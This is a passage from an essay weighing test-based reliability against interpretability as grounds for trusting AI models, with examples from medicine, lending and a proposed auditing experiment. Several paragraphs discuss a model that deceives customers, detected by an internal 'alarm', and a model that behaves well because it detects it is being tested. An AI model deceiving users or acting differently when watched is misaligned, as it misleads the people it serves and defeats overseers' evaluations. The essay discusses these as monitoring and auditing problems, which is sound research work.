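Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that a doctor can be justified in believing a medical algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, robustness tests, the algorithm's record in use, and expert knowledge. If an opaque model finds 95 of 100 tumours and an easily explained one finds 85, with the same number of false alarms, most patients would rightly prefer the opaque one. Durán and Jongsma also say that a reliable result doesn't settle how a doctor should act on it.

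Some interpretability researchers have moved in a similar direction. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that probes built from autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts than ordinary probes, which need no nameable features. Later that year, Nanda and colleagues proposed a pragmatic approach to interpretability in which researchers choose a concrete problem, try simple methods first, and judge them by measurable progress. They still look inside models but no longer aim for a complete account of how a network works.

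The same approach could make an imperfect deception detector useful. If an internal signal reliably appears before customers' complaints go missing, a company could call it "alarm 7" and have a person review every conversation that sets it off, without having to decide whether the model was lying.

Defenders of this view can add that descriptions of units have to pass tests too, so we might as well test the whole model instead.

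### Where test results are not enough

A test result supports trust only if the test resembles the cases where people will rely on the model. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the test data must be accurate and representative, conditions must not change much after the test, and the score must measure how well the model does what people are trusting it to do.

A model's test results may not hold in situations that weren't tested. Suppose a pedestrian detector finds 99% of pedestrians in tests that engineers ran in summer. The engineers can't infer from this score how well it will work in winter. But if they also know that the detector relies on a unit that responds to moving legs, they can predict trouble with long coats before an accident happens. A good description can therefore help them identify which new situations to worry about, which an overall score can't do. But if they checked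 the description only on the same summer pictures, it could also fail in winter.

If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, more tests of the same kind will produce more good results without making its behaviour after release more predictable. Evidence from inside the model is especially valuable in this case, and auditors can sometimes use it without being able to name the feature involved. If suppressing an unlabelled feature makes the model behave worse in tests, they have a reason to investigate.

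Reliability is also hard to measure when a model's decisions affect which outcomes anyone can observe. Suppose a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 665 of them repay. The bank knows that 95% of the applicants it approved repaid, but not how many of the other 300 would have. Browne and Swift argue more broadly that a prediction of a house's price can turn out to be wrong, but a decision about a loan, a job or bail creates the outcome. There may be no independent right answer to compare the decision with.

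Even perfect predictions wouldn't end every dispute about such decisions. An applicant might accept that people from her street repay less often and still object to a bank using her address. To make this objection, she has to know that her address affected the decision, and she can't learn that from a reliability score. This is a serious weakness of Krishnan's position when people have a right to challenge the reasons for a decision.

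Browne and Swift mention a simple remedy, giving the model only inputs with clear meanings. This gives up the main advantage of deep learning, its ability to work from raw data such as pixels. That is probably acceptable for loan decisions, since banks already work mostly with named quantities such as income and debt. It would be harmful in finding tumours in scans if it made the model miss more of them.

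### What would decide the dispute

An experiment could show whether stated meanings help people anticipate failures that tests miss. The organisers would plant faults in several models that appear only in situations the auditors can't test. All auditors would get the same ordinary test results, but they would receive different information about the models' internal units:

| Group | Additional information |
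|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Descriptions of units |
| C | The same descriptions, attached to the wrong units |
| D | Unnamed alarms with their past success rates |

The auditors would predict how each model will behave in new situations and say how confident they are. If group B predicted better than groups A and D, stated meanings would add something that ordinary tests and unnamed signals don't provide. If group D did as well as group B, the pragmatists would be right, at least for this task. Group C would show whether trust in descriptions is warranted. If its members became as confident as those in group B, the descriptions would be raising trust whether or not they were true.

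This experiment wouldn't settle what a bank owes the applicants it rejects, because that depends on whether they are entitled to understand and challenge its reasons. EU law already gives people that right for some automated decisions. If applicants have it, someone must be able to state the reasons in words they understand, even if the model's predictions are excellent.
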